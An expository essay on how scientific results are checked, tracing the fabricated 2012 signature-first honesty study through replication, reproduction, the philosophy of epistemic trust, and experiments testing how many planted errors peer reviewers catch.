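# How science checks its results: replication, peer review, citation and trust

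## What does it mean to check a scientific result?

Scientists check one another's work in several ways. Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers read the manuscript and comment on it. After publication, someone may rerun the analysis, repeat the experiment or search the data for mistakes. Few results go through all of these checks, and the people who check a result are seldom the ones who use it. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have long studied this division of labour, and researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have more recently tried to measure how well it works.

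One paper's history includes most kinds of check. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues published a study of honesty in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Forms usually have the signature at the end. Shu's team claimed that people cheat less if they sign at the top, promising to tell the truth before they report anything. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer in the United States, who had to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed first reported more miles, which the team took as more honest. Moving a signature costs little, and the idea spread. By 2020 peer-reviewed publications had cited the study 345 times and governments had worked on putting the idea into practice, according to Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus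 at the end does not decrease dishonesty*.

A reader could start by checking the arithmetic. Among customers who signed at the bottom, the average odometer reading rose from 75,034 to 98,705 miles, a gain of 23,671. Among those who signed at the top, it rose from 59,693 to 85,791, a gain of 26,098. The second gain is larger by about 2,400 miles, or 10.3%, which matches the published figure. The reader could then ask whether a different analysis would give the same answer, whether the 13,488 records match what customers wrote down, and whether a new group of people would behave the same way.

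The last thing to check is the inference that signing caused the difference, which can be wrong even if every number is right. The two groups' readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, six times the supposed effect. Random assignment of so many people should not leave a gap that large. Kristal and colleagues suggested that the randomization had failed, or had perhaps never taken place as instructed.

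### The kinds of check

*Reproducing* a result means running the original analysis again on the original data and checking whether it gives the reported numbers. This catches coding mistakes, copying errors and undisclosed steps. The insurance result passes this check, because the summary statistics that Kristal and colleagues published from the original file show the same difference.

A *robustness check* also uses the original data but analyses them in other reasonable ways, to see whether the conclusion depends on one particular choice. The insurance result also passes at least the most obvious of these checks, because the difference stayed statistically significant after Kristal and colleagues adjusted for the unequal starting mileages.

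Someone had made up the insurance data. After Kristal's team posted the file online, a group of anonymous researchers downloaded it, and in 2021 they published their findings with Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists. Most people drive a moderate distance, while a few drive very little or a great deal. In the file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no car had gone further. People also tend to round large numbers when they write them by hand. The earlier odometer readings contained many round numbers, but the later ones contained no more than chance would produce. Half the starting mileages for customers' first cars were in one typeface and half in another, 6,744 of each, and records in the second typeface looked like copies of records in the first with up to 1,000 miles added. Data Colada concluded that a random number generator had produced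 the later readings. The file does not show who fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

A result can pass both a reproduction and a robustness check even if the data behind it are worthless, because both checks take the data as given. Somewhat oddly, the standard lists of checks don't consistently include inspecting the data themselves. Dreber and Johannesson (2025), in *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics*, distinguish five types of check, from rerunning the computation to testing the idea by new means, and none involves looking for signs that the data are false.

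A *replication* tests the same claim again with new data. A *direct replication* follows the original method as closely as possible, and a *conceptual replication* tests the same idea by a different method. Kristal's team did both, starting with five conceptual replications in which people rolled dice or solved anagrams for money and then reported their scores. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of them. But these results were weak grounds for rejecting the original claim, because the effect could have depended on the official setting. The original experiments used tax and insurance forms, on which people expect to sign at the end and may fear punishment for lying, while the new ones used ordinary participation forms.

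The team therefore repeated the first laboratory experiment of 2012, including the tax form, with 1,235 participants instead of 101. This sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The original experiment had shown a drop in overclaiming of about one standard deviation. The replication showed a drop of 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

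Even a failed replication this clear does not explain the original result. Kristal and colleagues listed chance in a small sample and poor supervision of the experiment as possible causes. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later raised questions about that experiment's data as well. The team did not repeat the insurance study, so the fabrication in it would have gone unnoticed if they had not also posted the file.

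The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) states that, in general, a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and one failure does not refute it. An unknown influence, an uncontrolled variable, sloppy work or bad luck can all make a second study come out differently. No study can be repeated exactly, either. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large project that *Nature* published in 2026, gives the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone who repeats it today can use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim, which the researcher has to settle on theoretical grounds before collecting any data.

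In *peer review*, which comes earlier than all of these, other researchers, called referees, assess a manuscript before a journal publishes it. They mostly judge the text: whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions go beyond the evidence, and whether the authors have explained what they did. The journal *eLife* publishes its referees' reports, and those on *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, by Cobey, Fehlmann and colleagues, are fairly typical of careful refereeing. One referee objected that the authors generalized to whole disciplines from databases that might not represent them. He also worried that the people classifying the articles knew the study's purpose. Another followed the link to the data and found the study protocol but no data. Without the data, referees can see that a claim is too broad or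 a table incomplete, but not whether the entries in the table are true.

### Two words that trade places

The referee who looked for the data also complained that the paper defined "reproducibility" with a quotation that, in its source, defines "replication", and that it used the two words interchangeably. The National Academies found that scientific fields also disagree about the words, and that what one field calls "reproducibility" another calls "replication". Political scientists historically used "replication" for both. Since the early 1990s, computational scientists have called research "reproducible" when its data and code are available for others to run. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, adopted the reverse convention, using "replication" for checks that reused the original authors' materials and "reproduction" for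 checks that built everything anew.

The National Academies call a result reproducible if the same data, code and methods give consistent results, and replicable if studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results. They use "generalizability" for whether a result holds in other populations or settings. From here on, "reproduction" and "replication" have these meanings. This report's finer division into robustness checks, direct replications and conceptual replications is closer to Dreber and Johannesson's.

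### Independence

Several checks give more assurance than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose two laboratories measure a protein in blood with an antibody, a molecule that should attach only to that protein. The laboratories are in different countries and work honestly and carefully, but both buy the antibody from the same supplier, whose batch attaches to the wrong protein. Their measurements agree, and both are wrong. The agreement is no evidence that the antibody works, since the same faulty batch produced both results.

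Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 5% chance of reaching the wrong answer through some mistake of its own. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both laboratories go wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If there is also a 5% chance that the shared batch is bad, and a bad batch misleads everyone who uses it, the chance that both go wrong rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or about 5.2%. A third laboratory using the same antibody lowers this to just over 5%, and no number of further laboratories using it can bring the chance below 5%. Adding one laboratory that uses a different antibody would therefore reduce the chance of error more than adding any number that use the same one.

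The National Academies make the same point with an archery target. Arrows that land close together in the outer ring look impressive to anyone who cannot see the bull's-eye. Scientists likewise cannot see the true value they are trying to measure, so measurements that agree closely may only share "a more consistent bias".

An *independent check* is one whose errors do not share a cause with the errors of the work it examines or of other checks. A check can be independent in some respects and not in others. Someone who reproduces an analysis inherits every fault in the data, which is why the insurance result could be reproduced. A direct replication has fresh data but the old design, so a misleading task will mislead again. A conceptual replication shares the least with the original, but a different outcome is then hardest to interpret, as Kristal's team found with the dice and anagrams. No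 single study can be both the most independent check and the easiest to interpret, which is a good reason to want more than one kind.

Statistical methods can also hide a lack of independence. The 2026 project in *Nature* compared thirteen ways of judging whether a replication succeeded. The most generous was to pool the original data with the new data. But the original had been chosen because it was positive, so the pooled result is not an independent test of the claim.

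All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper took part in Kristal's replication. Their involvement makes its failure, if anything, more convincing than one from a rival group, because they had a stake in the effect being real and the team had registered its methods and analysis before starting.

### Witnesses who were not in the room

The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, adopted the motto *Nullius in verba*, or "take nobody's word for it." To follow it literally, each member would have to see every experiment for himself. The Society's most celebrated instrument made this unworkable almost from the start.

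In 1659 Robert Boyle, a natural philosopher and son of the very rich Earl of Cork, had an air-pump built, largely by his assistant Robert Hooke. A glass vessel of about 30 quarts sat above a brass cylinder with a piston. An operator cranked the piston up and down and worked two valves by hand, drawing out a little air each time, until the piston became too hard to move. Boyle could then study how a barometer or an animal behaved in the near-vacuum. The pump was leaky, difficult to operate and very expensive. In *Pump and Circumstance*, the historian Steven Shapin (1984) could trace only about half a dozen others in the decade after its invention, in places such as Oxford, The Hague and Paris.

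Boyle did not yet count an observation as a fact if only one person had made it. He compared this to a murder trial, in which one witness is not enough to convict but two of equal credit may be. The comparison depends on the witnesses being independent, since two people watching the same leaky pump can make the same mistake. To get more witnesses, the Society had the machine brought into its public rooms, and Hooke proposed that those present sign a register of what they had seen. Boyle named his more distinguished witnesses in print, among them the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren. The new method kept the old social rules about whom to believe, so an Oxford professor's word carried more weight than a peasant's.

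Boyle also wrote his reports in enough detail for others to repeat the experiments, but hardly anyone managed it. Seven years after the first trials, he had heard of only one or two other working air pumps, and he later wrote that others would probably never re-examine many of his experiments.

Shapin thinks the detail had another, more important use. A reader who could picture the experiment vividly enough would feel no need to have been there or to repeat the work. Shapin calls this *virtual witnessing*, and he and Simon Schaffer develop the idea at length in *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of their book on Boyle's dispute with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Boyle used realistic engravings of his own pump, with shadows and cut-away parts, rather than a diagram of pumps in general. He deliberately wrote long, crowded sentences. He reported leaks and failed trials, partly to reassure beginners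 and partly because admitting his failures made him seem honest. He also kept his account of what happened separate from his guesses about why.

A modern methods section also makes its readers virtual witnesses, and they too see only what the author shows them. Readers of the 2012 paper could picture insurance customers filling in their forms, but this didn't help them detect the fraud. Data Colada proposed requiring researchers to post their data, because a data file may contain information that its author never meant to show.

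By the twentieth century, the scientific community as a whole was expected to do the checking that the motto had required of each member. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science. Under this norm, scientists withhold judgement on a claim, whoever made it, until they have examined it against evidence and logic. The skepticism is organized because journals, referees and rivals scrutinize claims as part of an institution, so the norm can hold even if each scientist takes most results on trust, as long as someone checks them.

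A result is *checkable* if the data, the code or a good enough description is available, and it has been *checked by someone* once another person has used them. The National Academies separate the two, although their word "reproducible" covers both. Karl Popper, the philosopher most associated with the demand that science be testable, moves between them in a single passage. He writes that scientists do not accept even their own observations until they have "repeated and tested them", and that the repetition convinces them that the events are "in principle inter-subjectively testable".

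A result can also be *checked by the person relying on it*. Starting in 2020, outsiders could download the insurance file, and by 2021 a handful of people had examined it. An official who had moved the signature box on a tax form years earlier had no public file to check and, like most people who use a scientific result, would have had to trust that someone else had checked the data. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists also depend on this kind of trust for most of what they know.

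## Why must scientists rely on results they have not checked?

Suppose a paper rests on 40 earlier results, and each would take six months to repeat. Checking them all would take one scientist 20 years. If each of those results depends on 40 more, with no overlap, the next layer holds 1,600 results and would take 800 years. Papers in the same field share many of their sources, but even if nine in ten of the 1,600 were duplicates, the remaining 160 would take 80 years. Roush (2012) points out in *Fallibility and Authority* that a scientist who had to repeat all her predecessors' experiments would never have time for a new one.

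Sixteen hundred scientists could check the second layer in six months if each repeated one result. Each would then have seen only one result first-hand and would have to rely on colleagues for the other 1,599, so dividing the work saves time only if the scientists trust one another.

Besides lacking time, most people cannot get into an observatory or a chemical laboratory. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, and Harry Prosch wrote in 1977 that a layman who did get in would not know how to use the instruments and might well break them. They added that if he made an observation that contradicted accepted science, he would be right to assume that he had made a mistake, as students do. Hardwig (1985) quotes this passage in *Epistemic Dependence* and adds that, after a losing struggle with first-year calculus, he doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, however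 long he tried.

Some evidence is also unavailable to nearly everyone. A hospital, for example, cannot give its patients' records to every reader of a study. Other evidence can be collected only once. After a supernova has faded, astronomers cannot photograph it again. They can reanalyse the old photographs, but they still have to trust that the observers took them when and where they said.

### Good reasons without the evidence

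Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else does. Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer, and she tells a friend. The friend has never seen the studies but has good reason to think that she knows them, so the friend's belief is rational too. Philosophers have usually taken a good reason for a belief to be evidence that the belief is true. By that standard, scientists have no good reason for most of what they believe, because other people have the evidence. Hardwig rejected the standard because it would make most beliefs in any complex society irrational, and the society's members would become less rational as it found out more.

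The friend's reasons, though, are evidence that the researcher has done the necessary work and knows what she is talking about. They don't strengthen the case against laetrile itself. If one person believes something on another's word, and that person believes it on a third's, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence. Philosophers call the friend's position *epistemic dependence*, meaning that he has good reason to believe something because someone else has the evidence for it.

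One could object that an expert's word is itself evidence, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. Hardwig replied by describing two experts who disagree. The friend's confidence in the first expert gives the second no reason to change her mind; only the first expert's studies could do that. He admitted that whether an expert's word counts as evidence depends partly on what "evidence" means, but thought that most of his argument would hold either way, since the friend's reasons still depend on the researcher's.

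The friend could try reading about cancer and deciding for himself. Hardwig thought this would usually leave him worse off, because he would replace a tested belief with a cruder one. He could ask other doctors whether the researcher is competent, but then he would be relying on them. He can still reasonably object that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought such objections mattered less among specialists, who can test each other's arguments and will expose dishonest colleagues. The insurance study doesn't fit this view well. Many behavioural scientists had the skill to spot the fabrication, but it took nine years to be exposed, and for eight of those years they had no file to examine.

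### Ninety-nine authors

Scientists depend on one another even within their own fields. Hardwig observed that they repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems fishy. Most of their footnotes are appeals to authority. A scientist becomes an expert partly by trusting others' work on most of her own subject, as a layperson would.

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper of three and a half pages, published in 1983, with 99 authors. They had fired high-energy photons into a chamber of hydrogen at Stanford to measure how often this produced charmed particles, which decay almost at once. One of them, William Bugg, described the work to him. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. Five groups then went through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved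 charmed particles. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

A physicist who lived long enough to do all this alone would have wasted her time, because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. She would also have needed several careers' worth of training. Many of the 99 authors did not know where a given number in their own paper came from. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have built the equipment. The paper was unusual but not an isolated case. Of 42 particle-physics articles that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months of 1983,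 Hardwig counted five with more than 40 authors and only five with a single author.

### Who knows the answer?

In a simplified version of such an experiment, one physicist knows that the beam had the right energy, and another knows that the 47 events are genuine. A third accepts both facts from them and calculates how often charmed particles appear, and a theorist reads the answer in a journal. Nobody has all the evidence, so it is unclear whether anybody knows the answer. If nobody does, most collaborative science never produces knowledge. Hardwig did not adopt this conclusion himself and thought it would take courage to accept.

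So either people can know things without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding them, or only the group knows, and a physicist should say "we know" rather than "I know". In 1985 Hardwig suggested that the second answer might be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he gave more weight to individuals. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, he defended a principle of testimony, which says that someone with good reasons to believe that a colleague has good reasons for a claim therefore has good reasons to believe the claim too. This lets an individual scientist know things for which only a colleague has the evidence.

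The best argument that individuals can know things this way comes from ordinary life. As Roush notes, people know their own date of birth because they have good reason to believe their parents. If other people's evidence could never be enough, nobody would know their own birthday. Some of Hardwig's critics, including Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, think the dilemma does not arise. As Miller and Freiman explain in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, a reader normally has indirect evidence, such as several reports of the same fact, signs that the source is sincere and competent, and a record of successful predictions. If there is enough of this evidence, the reader is not trusting blindly and can know the result in the usual way. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) proposes instead that trust itself can ground knowledge.

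Miller's *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community and Possibly None* makes the most forceful case that some knowledge belongs to a group. In November 1919 a newspaper headline announced that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's theory of general relativity, which predicts that the sun bends starlight. John Earman and Clark Glymour later argued that Arthur Eddington, who had designed the experiment, discarded 18 unfavourable photographic plates without a scientific reason. (Daniel Kennefick disputes this, but the argument only requires that it could have happened.) The argument compares two readers of the same headline in different possible worlds. Relativity is true in both worlds, but Eddington did the work properly in the first and fudged it in the second. The readers have the same true belief and the same grounds for trusting the newspaper, yet Miller holds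 that only the first reader knows that relativity is true. Since the readers' own evidence is identical, the difference must lie in the evidence that Eddington's team has.

Indirect evidence cannot explain this difference, because both readers have the same amount. A critic can deny that even the luckier reader knows, since that reader would have believed the headline anyway. Miller replies that this would rule out much of what people count as knowledge, because scientists cut corners often enough that many sound results must come from people who would have announced them on weaker evidence. But Miller's reader does know something as an individual, so the two sides of the dilemma are closer than they look. On both sides, some person or team must have good evidence, and no number of trusting readers can make up for its absence.

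Those who favour the group disagree about its size. Alexander Bird includes the whole scientific community, because every scientist uses theories, equipment and software that others produced. Miller and Freiman report that K. Brad Wray thinks only members of research teams depend on one another closely enough to form such a group.

### Overlapping neighbourhoods

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi argued that scientists can keep to similar standards without a central authority to impose them, even though science is too large for anyone to survey. Scientists can judge their own specialty and some of the work next to it. A geneticist can follow a good deal of biochemistry, a biochemist a good deal of organic chemistry, and a chemist some physics. Polanyi called these areas overlapping neighbourhoods and argued that chains and networks of them cover the whole of science. The geneticist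 cannot assess the physicist's work, but she can rely on the biochemist, who can rely on the chemist.

Polanyi's claim was about scientific merit, meaning whether work is plausible, original and worth doing. Agreement on merit is weaker than a check of each result, because someone from a neighboring field can tell that a method is respectable without knowing whether the author used it carefully or honestly.

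Even judgements of merit may become unreliable over a long chain. Suppose each neighbour judges correctly 95% of the time, and one wrong judgement spoils the chain. Over ten links, the chance that every judgement is right is about 60%. A network is more reliable because it has other routes, but only if they don't all run through the same weak link. If several adjoining fields share a bad statistical habit, they will approve of one another's work.

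Some fields may not overlap. According to fieldwork that Miller and Freiman describe, researchers in interdisciplinary teams gradually learn one another's background assumptions, and one leader is typically responsible for combining their work. If the leader combines it wrongly, perhaps nobody else on the team can tell. Trust can also be circular. Geneticists may accept a technique because biochemists use it, while biochemists use it because geneticists do. Everyone can then point to a respectable colleague, even though none of them has the evidence.

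### Doubt needs trust too

The historian Steven Shapin argued in *A Social History of Truth* (1994) that people can doubt any particular claim, but only by relying on many others. Someone who doubted everything at once would have no way to check anything. A chemist who suspects a published result and repeats the experiment has to trust the labels on her bottles, the calibration of her thermometer and the colleague who prepared the sample. She can test the thermometer too, but she will need to rely on another instrument to do it.

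The people who exposed the insurance data also had to rely on things they had not checked. They had to assume that the file online was the one the original team had used, and that their own ideas about how real drivers behave were correct. They could have investigated either assumption, but they would have had to make other assumptions to do so.

Shapin's argument explains why distrust has to be selective, but not where to direct it. In seventeenth-century England, the main subject of his book, gentlemen believed other gentlemen partly because a man with an independent income supposedly had no motive to lie. They were less willing to believe women, servants and tradesmen. Rolin warns that prejudice can still make people seem more or less trustworthy than they are. In earlier work she argued that if a community habitually discounts women's findings, what it accepts as knowledge will be biased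 too.

### Choosing whom to believe

Scientists who work together can check more than each other's credentials. Susann Wagenknecht observed a research group at a Danish university and found that its members did not trust one another completely. They questioned colleagues about their work and noted how well they explained it, which she calls *explanatory responsiveness*. They compared what they heard with what they already knew, and considered where people worked and published. As Rolin emphasizes, collaborators therefore usually believed a result partly because they understood some of the evidence and partly because they trusted the person. The group was harmonious, so the study provides little evidence about how scientists behave when trust has broken down.

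Wagenknecht calls dependence *opaque* if the person relying on a result lacks the expertise to check it, and *translucent* if she has the expertise but leaves the work to someone else. Translucent dependence should be safer, but only if she sometimes checks the work. Coleman, a laboratory head quoted in Machery's *Science Without Trust* (2025), stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after seeing his exciting first results, but the colleague had been making the data up.

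A member of the public who hears two experts contradict each other cannot question them for months in a laboratory. Goldman suggested five things to consider, and Rolin discusses the problems with each. One is how well each expert answers the other's objections, although a practised speaker can answer smoothly and be wrong. Another is how many other experts agree, but Goldman himself saw that this fails if they are followers repeating a guru. Their agreement is then no better as evidence than agreement among laboratories that share one bad antibody. An outsider can also consider what other experts think of the two, as shown by the degrees, posts and awards the two have received, but then has to decide whether to believe those other experts.

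Goldman's fourth consideration is interests and biases. Finding a bias in research takes expertise, but finding out who paid for the research is easier. Kevin Elliott argues that funding matters most when the findings are ambiguous and the funder has both a strong incentive and an opportunity to influence them. The last consideration is the expert's track record. An outsider may be unable to tell whether an expert was right, but Goldman answered that some predictions are easy to check once they fall due. Someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether the sky goes dark. A track record is probably the best of the five where it is available, since it does not depend on another expert's opinion, but few findings about, say, human honesty can be tested so publicly.

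The 2012 signature study looked excellent by some of these signs, since it had appeared in a prominent journal and been cited hundreds of times. Elizabeth Anderson adds other signs that experts are not answerable to their colleagues, such as evading peer review, refusing to share data or repeating claims after others have refuted them. These would help readers identify a stubborn crank, but would be less helpful for spotting a false result that nobody has challenged.

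### Character and sanctions

In his 1991 paper, Hardwig based trust mainly on scientists' character. In Rolin's account of his view, a trustworthy scientist is honest, competent and conscientious, and can judge the limits of her own knowledge. The main alternative is to assume that scientists act in their own interests and to arrange incentives so that lying does not benefit them. Roush compares this with eating in an unfamiliar restaurant. A diner who knows nothing about the cook, or about how to cook, can still reasonably expect a safe meal because inspectors visit, violations can close the restaurant and news of sick customers travels fast.

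Science protects its readers less well than restaurants protect diners. Food poisoning usually shows itself within days, but a reader misled by a false result may never find out. Referees also mostly see the manuscript, whereas a health inspector goes into the kitchen. Karen Frost-Arnold argues that the appeal to self-interest wrongly assumes that someone will always detect bad behaviour and punish it effectively. One formal version of that appeal treats scientists as players in a repeated game who reward honest colleagues and punish dishonest ones. But as Miller and Freiman note in summarizing her criticism, some exchanges happen only once, some victims never learn they were deceived, and a graduate student can hardly punish a professor. Closer monitoring may also backfire if scientists take it as a sign of disrespect. Hardwig himself concluded that no institutions are "people-proof".

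Sanctions are still useful, because they reduce how much scientists have to find out about each other. Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other. Neither is quite enough, even when everyone is honest. Researchers who want fewer false alarms usually have to accept more missed effects or collect more data. Wilholt (2013) therefore argues in *Epistemic Trust in Science* that trusting a colleague's result involves assumptions about how she made such trade-offs. A toxicologist who demands very strong evidence before calling a pesticide harmful may be honest and skilled, but a regulator worried about missing a danger could still be wrong to rely on her negative result.

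Machery thinks scientists can do without trust altogether. He defines trusting a colleague as acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she says. Relying on her requires assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers play their best hitters even though those hitters fail more often than they succeed. Scientists could likewise use a colleague's result while suspending judgement about whether it is right, provided they have real indications of her competence and intentions.

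This attitude is sensible for one result, but the uncertainty builds up when a paper depends on many. If each of 40 results has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are unrelated, the chance that all 40 are right is about 1.5%. At 99% each, it is only about 67%. A paper that needed all 40 to be right could not rely on results that only might be true. Few papers need all their sources equally, though, so a scientist who relies on colleagues in Machery's sense has good reason to find out which results her conclusion depends on and check those first.

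### Who vouches for the signs?

All these signs of reliability are also second-hand. A reader learns from other people that a journal is careful or a professor distinguished. Checking on those people leads to still more people, and may end up taking as much effort as studying the original evidence. Rolin, who raises this problem, answers that people may sometimes treat others as trustworthy by default until they have a reason for doubt. A scientist can look up a collaborator's publications but largely has to take the collaborator's honesty for granted, since past conduct can never fully establish it. Trusting by default reduces the checking scientists have to do, but it also helps a fraudster who is careful not to arouse suspicion.

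Scientists don't have to investigate the source of every result separately, because one fact about an institution can apply to thousands of results. Someone who knows that a journal makes authors post their data knows something about every paper in it. But Gloria Origgi points out, in Miller and Freiman's summary, that nobody is sure how closely indicators of reputation match reliability. These indicators also affect one another. A paper in a famous journal attracts citations, citations help its author get a job at a famous university, and the job may make the next paper easier to publish. A reader who counts the journal, the citations and the university as three separate signs may have little more evidence than one of them would provide.

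Researchers can test how reliable a sign of quality is without checking every result that has it. If 10 of the 40 results behind a paper are wrong, repeating five of the 40, chosen at random, would take two and a half years instead of 20 and would have a 78% chance of including at least one wrong result. Researchers can similarly check a sample of results that share a sign of quality and count how many hold up. Everyone else then has to trust the people who did the checking, but there are far fewer of them, and others can examine their work. Researchers have also tested peer review, which many readers treat as the minimum sign of a sound paper, more directly by sending referees manuscripts with deliberate errors.

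## What do referees check, and who finds the errors they miss?

An editor who receives a manuscript either rejects it or sends it to researchers in the field, usually two or three. Each gets the text, tables and figures, often with a supplement, and returns a report and a recommendation a few weeks later. The editor then decides. Journals seldom pay referees. Worldwide, referees spend more than 100 million hours a year on this work, according to an estimate cited in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026).

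Referees in one trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. In that time they can judge the argument and notice earlier work that the authors have overlooked. They don't normally open the raw data or run the code, even if the authors have supplied both, and they hardly ever see the experiment. They may not follow all the reasoning on the page either. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked its referees to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on a form reprinted in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who chose 3, "fairly confident", or lower also declared that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

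A few journals add their own checks to those of the referees. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose staff rerun authors' code before publication where they can. This team is separate from the referees and starts after they have finished.

Refereeing began as a way of choosing what to print. In 1752 the Royal Society set up a committee to select papers for its journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. The Society said the committee would choose papers for the interest of their subjects or how they treated them, and that authors would remain responsible for the facts. It began asking individual referees for written reports in the 1830s, but well into the twentieth century many editors consulted outsiders only when they felt unsure. *Nature* published Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA without sending it to a referee, and did not make refereeing a general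 rule until 1973. The historian Melinda Baldwin traces the idea that peer review certifies a result as sound to the United States in the 1970s, when scientists were defending their public grants against critics in Congress.

### Errors planted on purpose

In the 1990s medical journals began to test how much their referees noticed. In a study published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent 262 of the journal's referees a fictitious paper reporting that the drug propranolol relieved migraine. The paper contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The referees who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and about 7% of them recommended publication. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% did not realize that the results did not support the conclusions.

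In the same year Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the BMJ inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Godlee's team had hoped that referees would do better if they didn't know who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports, but neither made a detectable difference. One group of referees didn't know they were in a study, and their results did not differ significantly from the others', so the low scores probably weren't caused by referees making less effort on a test.

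The largest of these experiments was also at the BMJ. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 referees received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, over several months. The papers were real reports of randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, and the team had removed the original authors' names. Referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed a fault in how the researchers had assigned patients to groups, and were worse at noticing errors about the study's context.

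The trial also tested training, which the same team had reported on in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). After reviewing the first paper, one group of referees attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the home-study group 3.14, against 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later the advantage was no longer clear. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 referees, and found no effect on the quality of reports, although results varied a good deal between trials.

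Longer training may help more. Rohmann and colleagues followed 80 doctoral students through a course of about 18 weeks in which they refereed manuscripts under consideration at the BMJ. Editors scored the reports written after the course higher than those written before it, by a median of half a point on a five-point scale, without knowing which were which. The study had no control group, and the editors scored the reports rather than counting the errors that students found. Rohmann's team also could not show that the students had become as good as the journal's usual referees.

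Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who was evidently one of the referees in Godlee's experiment, has objected to this way of counting. She had told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three and offered to say more, but they never asked. She was sure that many other referees had done the same. If so, the experiment counted only the errors they wrote down. Schroter's team accepted that some referees might have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. But that can't explain the low counts among referees who did not recommend rejection. They had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the faulty assignment of patients, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

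Greenhalgh's objection matters more for the editor's decision, because an editor may need only one good reason to reject a paper. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained referees recommended rejection, even though they found on average about two of the nine errors. Refereeing therefore works better for keeping a very bad paper out of a journal than for listing its errors. If the editor asks for revisions instead, the authors will fix the errors the referees listed, and the rest will be published.

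An editor also hears from more than one referee. At the rate for Schroter's first paper, each referee has about a 29% chance of finding any given major error. If every error were equally hard to find and the referees worked independently, three of them would together find 64% of the errors, or 5.7 of the nine. But some errors are easier to see than others. If each referee had a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of the other six, a single referee would still find 2.58 on average. Three referees would together find only 4.9, because they would often find the same easy ones. All three would miss any given hard error about two-thirds of the time. Adding a statistician might help more than adding a third referee with the same training as the first two.

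The BMJ does not normally send its referees papers with as many errors as were planted in these, but the evidence from ordinary manuscripts is not much more encouraging. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomized trials in which referees identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. A careful reader could have found all of these errors in the text, but could not have found the made-up odometer readings in the 2012 signature study that way.

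### When two committees read the same paper

NeurIPS has tested whether referees agree with one another, which is easier to measure than whether they are right. As organizers of the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

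The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers and got nearly the same result. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. For 24 papers, all the referees on one committee agreed on a decision and all the referees on the other agreed on the opposite one.

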